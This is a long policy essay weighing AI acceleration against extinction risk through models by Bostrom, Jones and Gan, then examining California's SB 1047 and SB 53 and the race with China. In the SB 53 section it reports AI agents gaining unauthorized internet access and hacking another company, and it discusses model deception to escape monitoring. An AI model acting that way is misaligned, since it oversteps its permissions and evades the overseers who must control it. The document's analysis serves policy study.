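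Whether delaying AI would lead to more deaths depends on which deaths AI would prevent and how soon. Researchers already use AI to predict the shapes of proteins, look for drugs and read medical images. To estimate how many lives this saves, they would need trials showing that patients live longer, since finding a candidate drug faster saves nobody if the drug fails. Even Nick Bostrom, who now favors moving quickly, doubts that AI just short of human level would cut death rates soon. New treatments have to pass long clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. Many people also die for lack of treatments that already exist, and preventing those deaths requires money and clinics more than discoveries. The manifesto's friendly-fire example is weaker still, because an army that used AI to avoid shooting its own soldiers could also use it to kill more enemy soldiers.

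The second step treats all regulation alike. A rule against training models beyond a certain size delays cures only if the cures depend on such models. The 2023 pause letter would have left ordinary research and existing products alone. Rules on drug approval and patient data may well matter more to medicine than any limit on frontier models. Regulation could also speed up a technology by preventing an accident that would turn the public against it. Techdirt's *New Year's Message* (2023) similarly says that ignoring the hard questions about technology "actually limits growth".

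Accelerationists can answer with historical examples, as *The Enemies of Progress*, an essay on the site From the New World, does. It argues that regulation stifled nuclear power and created an "invisible graveyard" of patients who died waiting for drugs, and it predicts that slowing AI would likewise kill hundreds of thousands of Americans, if not millions. Drug approval does involve a tradeoff between safety and speed, and regulators hear more about the patients a bad drug harms than about those a late drug fails to save. But the essay overstates its case. It says that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission banned new plants for fifty years, though the commission licensed two reactors in Georgia in 2012 that now produce power. Its example of fast medicine, Operation Warp Speed, was itself a government program, which paid companies to develop and manufacture COVID-19 vaccines. The essay also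 drops Andreessen's distinction between bad ideas and bad people, and says that anyone who believes in progress must regard some people as "a fundamental moral evil".

Even if the first two steps hold, the conclusion depends on the net number of lives lost, because a delay that causes some deaths may prevent others by making a catastrophe less likely. The word "murder" also implies that preventing a cure from existing is morally the same as killing the people it would have cured. Most people distinguish between the two. If Andreessen rejects that distinction, he has to apply the same standard to AI companies. A company that launched a system with one chance in a thousand of killing everyone would then be answerable for about eight million expected deaths.

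### A break-even calculation

About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of about 8.2 billion. The assumption most favorable to the accelerationists is that AI would end all death on the day it arrived. In that case, a year's delay would lead to 60 million more deaths, or about 0.7 percent of everyone living. Each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths. So among people now alive, the delay would save more lives than it lost only if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

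If AI would avert only a fifth of deaths, the year costs 12 million lives and the break-even point drops to about 0.15 percentage points. In general:

required cut in extinction risk = share of deaths AI would avert × 0.7 percentage points × years of delay

The six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute requested would have had to cut the risk by about 0.37 percentage points in the first case and 0.07 in the second.

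These thresholds are low for anyone who shares Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10 chance of existential catastrophe from AI. In the first case, a year of work would have to lower the risk from 10 percent to 9.3 percent. For someone who puts the whole risk at 0.5 percent, a year's delay can't be justified in the first case even if it removes the danger completely, though it could be in the second. Andreessen never gives a probability, but the murder charge makes sense only if a delay would barely reduce the risk.

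The count gives all deaths equal weight, but most people who die in a given year are old. If each person saved in the one-fifth case gains ten years of life, while the average person would lose forty to extinction, the break-even point measured in years of life falls to about 0.04 percentage points. If AI ended aging altogether, the old would gain as many years as the young, and this correction would no longer apply.

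Counting quality of life, by contrast, raises the reduction in risk needed to justify a delay. If AI made everyone's life twice as good without lengthening it, a year's delay would deprive each person of one year of the improvement. Extinction would deprive them of forty years at the doubled level, equivalent to eighty years at today's. The delay would then have to cut the risk of extinction by 1.25 percentage points to break even. Accelerationists could therefore demand a larger reduction in risk by appealing to better lives than by appealing to the deaths the manifesto emphasizes, provided that AI brought so large an improvement to everyone.

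### Bostrom on speed and safety

The calculation also leaves out people not yet born, and counting them reverses the argument. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) starts from a premise that accelerationists would welcome. Advanced technology could support vast numbers of happy people across the reachable universe, so every year of delay loses an enormous number of potential lives. But Bostrom concludes that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should maximize the safety of technological development rather than its speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years loses a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. He estimates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

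Anyone who denies that merely possible people have a claim on us can reject that conclusion. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) examines what follows if only people now alive count. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that everyone also dies if nobody builds it, at a rate of 170,000 a day. He likens humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, rather than to someone playing Russian roulette. The operation might kill the patient at once, but the disease will eventually be fatal without it.

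In his simplest model, people have an average of forty years left to live without superintelligence. If it arrives safely, their risk of dying stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. An immediate launch with a probability x of killing everyone therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only twenty years, x would have to be below 33 percent.

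The 97 percent figure is easy to misuse. It compares launching now with never launching, although most governments and companies could also launch later. It is based on average life expectancy, which is the same whether there is a 97 percent chance that everybody dies or a certainty that 97 percent of people die. It also treats a 1,400-year life as worth thirty-five lives of forty years, though few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Bostrom accepts that point and goes on to models that assume more caution and include more options.

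In the models of timing, the danger shrinks as safety research advances, while people go on dying of other causes. The best moment to launch comes when another year of waiting would lose as much as it gains. Write p for the initial risk, r for the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ for the death rates before and after a successful launch. The best waiting time is then

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

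or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong lists the results, of which these are a selection:

| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
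| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the model, launching early is best when safety progress is very slow, because waiting adds little safety. When progress is very fast, a short wait is enough to finish the work. Long waits are best when progress is between these extremes. Many of them are far longer than the six-month pause proposed in 2023, which alarmed accelerationists, even though the model gives no weight to future generations.

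The model also exaggerates the harm of short delays. It assumes a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, which gives people an average of forty more years. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.76 percent of the world's population a year, because most people die late in life. The model therefore overstates deaths in the first years of waiting by a factor of more than three. Using 0.76 percent instead lengthens the eight-month wait in the table to about eleven years. That overcorrects, since the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. The right answer lies somewhere in between, but it is still much less favorable to speed than the paper suggests.

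Other assumptions change the best launch date as much. In the basic model, with an initial risk of 50 percent and safety progress of 1 percent a year, it is best to launch superintelligence immediately. If people care 3 percent less about each successive year, it is best to wait 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, it is best to launch immediately again.

Bostrom is most concerned with when a pause happens. He expects researchers to learn fastest once they have a finished system to examine, so he favors moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a pause could come too early, shift work to less scrupulous developers, require controls that drift toward totalitarianism, or become a permanent ban. The old, the sick and the poor have the most to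 gain from moving quickly, so giving their interests extra weight shortens the ideal delay.

One of Bostrom's results counts against Andreessen's argument. If effective treatments for aging arrived without superintelligence, waiting for superintelligence would do much less harm. Bostrom thinks that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to put off superintelligence for fifty years. On this reasoning, the case for hurrying toward superintelligence weakens as ordinary medical AI improves, although the manifesto treats medical AI and superintelligence as the same cause.

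A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* predicted that people would quote the paper in support of acceleration, although the commenter considered it a calculation with "close to zero relevance for policy". In reply, someone conceded that the viewpoint was not one to endorse "all-things-considered", but defended working out what one part of a complicated ethics implies. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls the paper's accelerationism "abhorrent" under present circumstances. At 58, he is in an age group that should be more willing than most to gamble on longer life, but he expects the race to superintelligence to lower his own chance of reaching 65.

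### What a delay would buy

Every calculation of this kind depends on how much safer a year's work would make AI, and nobody has measured that. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models this uncertainty. In the model, an AI company divides its computing power among serving paying customers, research on more capable models, and research on safety. Safety research produces knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous, but at an unknown rate.

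Gan considers a scenario in which development at full speed carries a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control of AI. A company could instead put all its computing power into safety research first, then follow its original development plan. Because its computing power keeps growing, the delayed development would need a smaller share of it, leaving more for safety. With no milestone delayed by more than twelve months, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent. This drop of 67 percentage points is about ninety times the break-even figure for a one-year delay. Customers would lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services.

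The scenario's figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not data. It also defines catastrophe as permanent loss of control, which might not kill everyone. Most important, it assumes that safety research is reasonably productive, with an all-out effort halving the danger about every three months. If the true productivity were below 57 percent of that, no policy could keep both the monthly danger and the delay within the limits that Gan sets. A regulator would have to choose the rules before knowing the true productivity. That uncertainty is a better objection to a pause than anything in the manifesto, but it is also a reason to find out how productive safety research is before building something dangerous.

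### Growth against extinction

Andreessen's texts promise wealth as well as health. The Stanford economist Charles Jones has asked how much risk of extinction that wealth would be worth. The first model in Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, lets society choose how many years, T, to run an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate g but has a probability δ each year of ending humanity. Society survives with probability e^(−δT), and each person then consumes c = c₀e^(gT), where c₀ is today's level. Running the AI a little longer adds growth but puts everything gained so far at risk. Jones shows that society should stop at the level of consumption c* where

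v(c*) = g/δ, with v(c) = u(c) / [u′(c) × c]

Here u(c) is the well-being a person gets from consuming c, and u′(c) is the extra well-being from consuming a little more. The ratio v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans behave as if a year of life were worth around $250,000, and they consume about $40,000 a year, so v is now about 6. If AI brings 10 percent growth at a 1 percent annual risk, g/δ is 10, so society should run it until v rises from 6 to 10. If the risk is 2 percent, g/δ is only 5, so society should switch the AI off immediately.

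How long v takes to reach 10 depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption adds the same well-being whether the person is rich or poor. Consumption then has to rise 55-fold, which takes forty years and carries a one in three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows. Consumption then has to rise by only 57 percent, and society stops after four and a half years, having accepted a 4 percent risk of extinction. Jones says the annual risks of 1 and 2 percent are "completely made up", so the model is useful for showing how much the results depend on γ and δ.

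In the second model, society decides once whether to adopt AI, and the risk comes all at once. The table shows the highest risk worth taking if AI brings 10 percent growth or infinite consumption, each with and without a halved death rate. Halving the death rate would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Without AI, consumption grows at 2 percent a year.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
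|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Jones favors values of γ above 1, because at 1 or below the model implies that any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. At γ = 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies very little risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* likewise found that prosperity could outweigh the loss from extinction only if well-being had no ceiling. Longer life is different because people can weigh it directly against the risk of death. Andreessen's few lines on medicine therefore support his manifesto's conclusion much better than his many pages on growth and abundance.

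When Jones gives the future more weight, the acceptable risk depends on what AI brings. If it brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls toward zero, as *Astronomical Waste* would suggest. If it also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent, since every later generation would live longer too. This does not actually conflict with Bostrom, because Jones's planner must adopt AI now or never, so refusing it gives up longer lives forever. If the planner can wait and adopt a safer version, caution regains most of its appeal. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further.

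Tom Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) adds the option of a pause. A programming error in its first results hid some of the best choices, and Houlden's correction of August 2025 shows that pausing is optimal under some assumptions that had seemed to rule it out. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) considers spending money on safety instead of delaying AI. From the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value a life, Jones calculates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output. By comparison, the United States gave up about 4 percent of its output during the COVID-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. Safety research funded on that scale might make AI safer without delaying any cure, an option largely missing from both sides' slogans.

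### Replies to the manifesto

Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argued that the passage on saving lives would have made a powerful argument if Andreessen had stopped there, before listing enemies. That would certainly have been more persuasive, but the passage gives no estimate of the lives at stake or of the risk of going ahead. The manifesto ends with a list of people to read "in lieu of detailed endnotes and citations". In *Two kinds of Techno-Optimism*, Gary Marcus counts 56 allies on that list and nobody who disagrees, and he complains of a lack of respect for data.

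Other critics also like technology but object to how Andreessen describes them. 404 Media calls his opponent a straw man, since hardly anyone opposes technology itself and most critics want a say in how companies use it. Brian Merchant, who has written a book about the Luddites, says they were protesting against being forced into factories for lower wages, though the manifesto treats them as enemies of machines. In *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, David Meyer (2023) disputes the manifesto's claim that it is neither. The manifesto lists socialism and central planning among its enemies and looks forward to a population of fifty billion people who will go on to settle other planets.

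A more sympathetic explanation for the thinness of the argument is that Andreessen believes the public can't absorb a message as detailed as "build houses, power plants and medicines faster, but be careful with superintelligence". On this theory, society can only speed up or slow down progress as a whole, and any talk of extinction slows all of it. An accelerationist who believes this has reason to dismiss every warning, sound or not, because its effect on overall progress matters more than whether it is true.

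The theory has some truth in it, as the blunt arguments over COVID-19 restrictions showed. But societies have slowed nuclear power and genetic engineering without halting computing or medicine, so there is more than one dial. Believing the theory also tends to make it true, because people who refuse to separate good restrictions from bad ones leave the public less able to do so. Many advocates of caution would gladly see faster progress in housing, energy and medicine. They could support accelerationists more loudly on those subjects in return for a discussion of extinction on its merits. The manifesto leaves little room for such a bargain, since it treats concern about extinction as a symptom of demoralization.

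Andreessen has stood by the argument. On 1 January 2026, a16z reissued the podcast episode *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, first broadcast in October 2023, with an introduction crediting the manifesto with challenging "the prevailing pessimistic narrative" about technology. The firm has also reissued its interview about the June essay, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), whose summary still calls fears of existential catastrophe "misplaced". By then Andreessen was also putting money into politics, and the fight over AI regulation had moved to the states.

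## California's SB 1047 and what both sides said it would do

Senate Bill 1047 would have made AI developers in California legally responsible for guarding against catastrophes. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. Supporters said it would lower the risk of mass killing at little cost to companies. Opponents said it would send developers to jail, end open-source AI and drive the industry out of the state. Most arguments about AI catastrophe concern events that nobody has seen, but readers can check many of these claims against the bill's text.

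### What the final text required

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered AI models whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would change only with inflation. No publicly known model had passed the main threshold when the legislature voted.

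The bill's central term was "critical harm", which had four forms:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same amount of harm from a model acting with little human supervision, if a person who did the same thing would be committing a serious crime
- other harms of comparable severity

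SB 1047 does not define "mass casualties" and never mentions extinction. A legislator who thought AI could not cause extinction could still have voted for the bill out of concern about attacks on power stations or the use of nerve gas.

The bill required a developer, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent one. The bill banned release if an unreasonable risk remained. Developers also had to hire independent auditors every year from 2026, publish redacted versions of their protocols and audit reports, and tell the state attorney general about safety incidents within 72 hours. Operators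 of large computing clusters had to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

The attorney general could sue a developer who broke these rules. If the violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those fines would be $10 million and $30 million. Courts could also award damages and issue injunctions. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, they would consider the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks.

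Legislators softened the bill repeatedly. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists five amended versions between June and August alone. An earlier version on the legislative site LegiPlex required developers to decide, before training a model, whether they could make a "positive safety determination" about it. Critics objected that nobody can know what a model will be able to do before it exists. The August amendments removed a proposed regulatory agency, leaving a nine-member board to approve regulations, replaced a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar duty of reasonable care, and dropped a requirement to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Anthropic, which had asked for many of these changes, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

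### The supporters' case

In an August 2024 letter, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig called the bill the bare minimum for effective regulation. Hinton and Bengio had both signed the 2023 statement on extinction. In September, more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign the bill. They warned that the most powerful models might soon give more people access to biological weapons and make cyberattacks on critical infrastructure possible.

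The bill addressed those two dangers in its definition of critical harm. Supporters were only partly right to describe it as a light burden. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the required safeguards mostly amounted to having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it. This summarizes the rules on protocols fairly but omits the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A company could have followed a good protocol faithfully and still broken the law, because the protocol's quality was "relevant but not conclusive" under the bill.

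Supporters also said little about how much the bill would reduce the danger. It would have improved the chance that a developer noticed a dangerous capability before release and given the state a way to intervene. But the tests for these capabilities were immature in 2024, and an auditor could check whether a company had run the tests it promised without knowing whether those tests were any good.

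### Jail, open source and an exodus

The claim that developers could go to jail was the easiest to check. In July 2024, Wiener wrote to Andreessen Horowitz and to Y Combinator, a firm that invests in very young startups, to object to the claim that the bill would imprison people for failing to foresee how others might misuse their models. The claim was false about the bill that reached Newsom, which provided only civil penalties for developers. It had some basis in the perjury clause in the versions from early summer, since perjury is a felony in California, but it was still misleading about those versions. Perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so an honest developer who misjudged a risk would not have committed it.

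The warnings about open-source AI had more substance. Meta, which let anyone download its Llama models, argued that the bill would discourage companies from releasing models this way. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist known for the ImageNet image dataset, wrote in Fortune that the shutdown requirement would hurt open-source developers and that universities would suffer too. Her objection to the shutdown requirement doesn't apply to the final text, which required developers to be able to switch off only the copies they controlled, not those that strangers had downloaded. No university was spending $100 million on a training run. Meta's largest model at the time, Llama 3.1 405B, had taken about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, well below the bill's threshold.

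The ban on unreasonable risk would have been a bigger problem for the next generation of open models. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor users and block dangerous requests. Once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can remove the safeguards. The bill required developers to consider such modifications in their tests. If a copy without safeguards could help someone make a biological weapon, a court might well have found it unreasonable to publish the weights. Li and Meta were therefore right that the law could have stopped some open releases, though only of very large models that were dangerous once modified, and supporters would say the law was meant to stop those releases.

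The result here would have depended heavily on judges. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm to which the model had not materially contributed, but nobody knew how much help counted as material. Read literally, the definition of a "covered model derivative" included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which left out the cheap modifications that worried people most. The attorney general could have argued that the original model had still "materially enabled" the harm. Opponents could reasonably complain that such uncertainty would make companies cautious. But California's general negligence law already requires ordinary care, so a developer whose carelessness contributed to a disaster could have faced lawsuits with or without SB 1047.

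OpenAI told Wiener in August that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. The bill's definitions depend on the size and cost of training and don't mention where a company is based, so a developer that moved to Texas and kept selling to Californians would probably still have had to comply. That weakens the motive for moving, though it doesn't settle whether people would have left. Startups below the thresholds would have had no direct duties, but they could have lost access to large open models they built on. Opponents also argued that the bill would help China overtake the United States, which the next section examines.

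### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August 2024 and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Eight members of Congress from California had taken the unusual step of writing to Newsom about a state bill, and the San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that they called the concerns behind it "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

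In his veto message, Newsom (2024) did not repeat the claims about jail, open source or an exodus, though he began by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. He rejected the view that there was no problem to solve and agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He had two main objections to how the bill selected its targets. Because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, it might give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialized models could be as dangerous. It also applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

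The bill's text supports Newsom's first objection. Regulators could have lowered the threshold for training operations, but a model that cost $20 million to train from scratch would not have been covered, however dangerous it was. That gap is a reason to widen the bill, but Newsom also complained about its effect on basic functions, which is a reason to narrow it. Senator Wiener's office pointed out this tension in a statement and said the veto left companies building an extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions from American policymakers. Newsom's second objection is weaker because the same general-purpose model can write a birthday poem for one customer and plan a cyberattack for another. A rule based on the model's intended use would miss the danger that concerned the bill's supporters.

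### What survived in SB 53

Newsom asked a group of experts co-led by Li to propose a better approach. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended principles "rooted in an ethos of 'trust but verify.'" Wiener based SB 53 on it, and the bill passed the state Senate 37 to 0. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026. According to USSC's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, Wiener describes SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law.

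The table compares the vetoed bill with the new law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for companies with revenue over $500 million |
| Harm at issue | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
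| Release of a risky model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report |
| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Highest fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

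SB 53 still requires companies to write, publish and follow a safety framework. But for a model that used $1 billion of computing power, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $100 million under SB 1047 to $1 million. Although Newsom had objected to selecting models by size, SB 53 uses the same threshold for the number of operations as SB 1047. It also adds a revenue threshold that exempts smaller companies from most of its rules.

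Legislators weakened SB 53 as it moved through the Capitol. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists changes made to meet opponents' concerns. The changes removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, reduced the maximum fine, which had been $10 million, and excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized these late changes, which limit the law's new protections to employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found a danger would have to rely on older, more general laws.

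### The first year

SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and the broad prediction that state safety rules would cripple California's AI industry has not come true. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports striking advances since the law passed, in areas from mathematics to coding. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws (covered in a later section). But SB 53's record is a weak test of what opponents said about SB 1047, because Wiener left the provisions they feared most out of SB 53. Nobody has observed how a duty of reasonable care or a ban on risky releases would affect open models.

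SB 53's benefits are also hard to see. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in an internal test had gained unauthorized internet access and hacked another company. Mission Local reports that a state emergency official told legislators the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with it.

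Under SB 53, loss of control of a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model to escape its developer's monitoring also counts, but only if it materially increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. SB 1047 had a wider definition, which included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", whether or not anyone was hurt. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the OpenAI incident. That is plausible but not certain, because the vetoed bill also required that an incident "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, and lawyers could have argued over whether this one did. Either way, reporting would not have prevented the hack. The bill's audits might have exposed weak controls earlier, depending on what the auditors looked for.

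Members of Congress Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna told Mission Local they did not regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna said regulation belonged at the federal level. OpenAI, which also opposed the bill, now wants California to strengthen SB 53.

Enforcement may prove a bigger weakness than the definitions. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state will have to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An early dispute supports this. According to Controlplane Labs' blog post *They Asked for Regulation*, the watchdog Midas Project alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released a model without safeguards that its own published framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework did not require them in that case. SB 53 makes it an offense for a company to break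 its own framework, but only the attorney general can sue, and no independent auditor has to examine the facts first. The state's first summary of incident reports is due on 1 January 2027.

### Can regulation make AI more dangerous?

While SB 1047 was still before the state Senate, the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024) that people who fear AI should be wary of asking governments to control it. The argument relies on public choice theory, which assumes that officials and voters respond to incentives much as people in markets do. Politicians answer to one country's voters for a few years at a time, but the harm from a runaway AI would be global and might come long after they had left office, so they gain little by preventing it. They gain more from protecting well-organized groups and from developing AI quickly for military and other state purposes.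 Tabarrok therefore expected regulation to hold back useful applications while governments pushed ahead with the most dangerous ones.

The most popular reply on LessWrong came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI and was frustrated that the post ignored what supporters of regulation believe. He wrote that they know regulation often fails and that companies capture it, but think a world without it is "even more doomed". Another commenter asked why anyone would entrust the problem to firms that care about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that firms are better than governments at taking the future into account. He argued that a farmer about to retire won't exhaust the soil, because that would lower the price of the farm, but a politician near the end of a term has no comparable asset to sell.

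The example applies only to damage that lowers the value of the owner's property. Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people who own no part of the company, and shareholders can lose no more than they invested, whether the accident kills a hundred people or everyone. Tabarrok conceded that firms' incentives are badly misaligned in important ways, and said the question was whether governments could be relied on to improve them.

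The AI researcher Richard Ngo pressed Kokotajlo harder, doubting that people worried about extinction had thought much about how regulatory capture, in which companies bend rules to their own advantage, could increase the danger. Ngo argued that rules strict enough to satisfy someone who puts the chance of doom above 80 percent might themselves cause a catastrophe, either through totalitarianism or because governments turned out to be worse than companies at making AI safe. People who put the chance at 10 percent could then no longer support such rules. Kokotajlo answered that doctors operate on patients who would otherwise probably die, even though surgery often goes badly, and said he wanted specific rules, not more regulation in general. The analogy depends on how likely the patient is to die without surgery, since someone with a 10 percent chance of dying has much more to lose from a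 risky operation than someone with an 80 percent chance.

California's experience supports part of Tabarrok's argument. Its legislators yielded to organized interests, and both bills made exceptions for government. SB 1047 did not apply where it strictly conflicted with a federal contract, and SB 53 excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. If the most dangerous use of AI is military, neither bill would do much about it. But a law can be weak without increasing the danger. The usual account of regulatory capture also fits poorly, since OpenAI and Meta probably would not have fought SB 1047 if they had expected it to protect them from competitors. Regulation would make people less safe only if something else also happened, such as the public becoming less vigilant, as Newsom feared, or the state taking over AI development.

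At minimum, Kokotajlo proposed two reporting rules. Companies would have to tell the public what their internal systems could do, so that nobody could build human-level AI in secret, and publish their reasons for expecting those systems to behave as intended. SB 53 came close to the first rule. An earlier version would have made companies publish risk assessments of models they used only internally. The amended version instead has them send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must keep them confidential.

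## The claim that losing the AI race to China is the greater danger

Opponents of SB 1047 said that it would help China overtake the United States, and politicians have since raised the same objection to many other proposed limits on AI. People who make the strongest form of this argument accept that AI could cause a permanent disaster, but think this is most likely to happen if the wrong country builds the most powerful system first. On that view, a safety rule makes the world more dangerous if it causes the United States to lose its lead.

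### From "Situational Awareness" to the AI Action Plan

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who gave the argument its most influential form, also worried about losing control of AI. He had worked at OpenAI on methods for controlling superintelligence. In June 2024, after leaving the company, he published a book-length series of essays called "Situational Awareness". He thought it plausible that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Companies could then use huge numbers of copies to develop better AI, making a decade of progress in a year or less. Aschenbrenner thought this process, called recursive self-improvement, would turn a lead of months into "a decisive economic and military advantage". A dictator with that advantage could replace soldiers, police and officials with loyal machines, and would have little reason to fear a coup or an uprising.

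Aschenbrenner wanted the government to play a role in AI development. He thought Chinese spies could easily steal AI companies' secrets, so he called for much stricter security, and he expected the government to take over the last stage of development. He also argued that a comfortable lead over China would make AI safer, because the United States could spend some months of that lead on safety research.

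Vice President JD Vance has stressed the AI race while expressing little fear of AI itself. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, he said that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also warned other countries against relying on technology from authoritarian regimes. That May, Ross Douthat of the New York Times asked him whether the United States would pause if AI became dangerous. Vance answered that he didn't know, because China might not pause, and Americans might then be "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

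The Trump administration made the race official policy in July 2025 with its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race". The plan describes a race for "global dominance" and says that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. It tells federal agencies to remove rules that hinder AI and to consider a state's AI regulations when they award AI-related funds. It is less dismissive of safety than Vance's speech, since it also supports research on controlling AI and tests of frontier models for national security risks. But it doesn't explain why second place would be permanent, a part of the argument that comes from Aschenbrenner.

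### Three dangers under one name

People who warn about losing to China may have any of three disasters in mind, and they need different evidence for each.

One feared outcome is that China gains lasting military dominance. This would be terrible for the countries China coerced, but it would count as an existential risk only if it permanently destroyed most of humanity's potential. A government may still reasonably give military defeat enormous weight, since its first duty is to its own citizens. But to justify giving defeat the same special weight as extinction, it would have to show that humanity as a whole could never recover.

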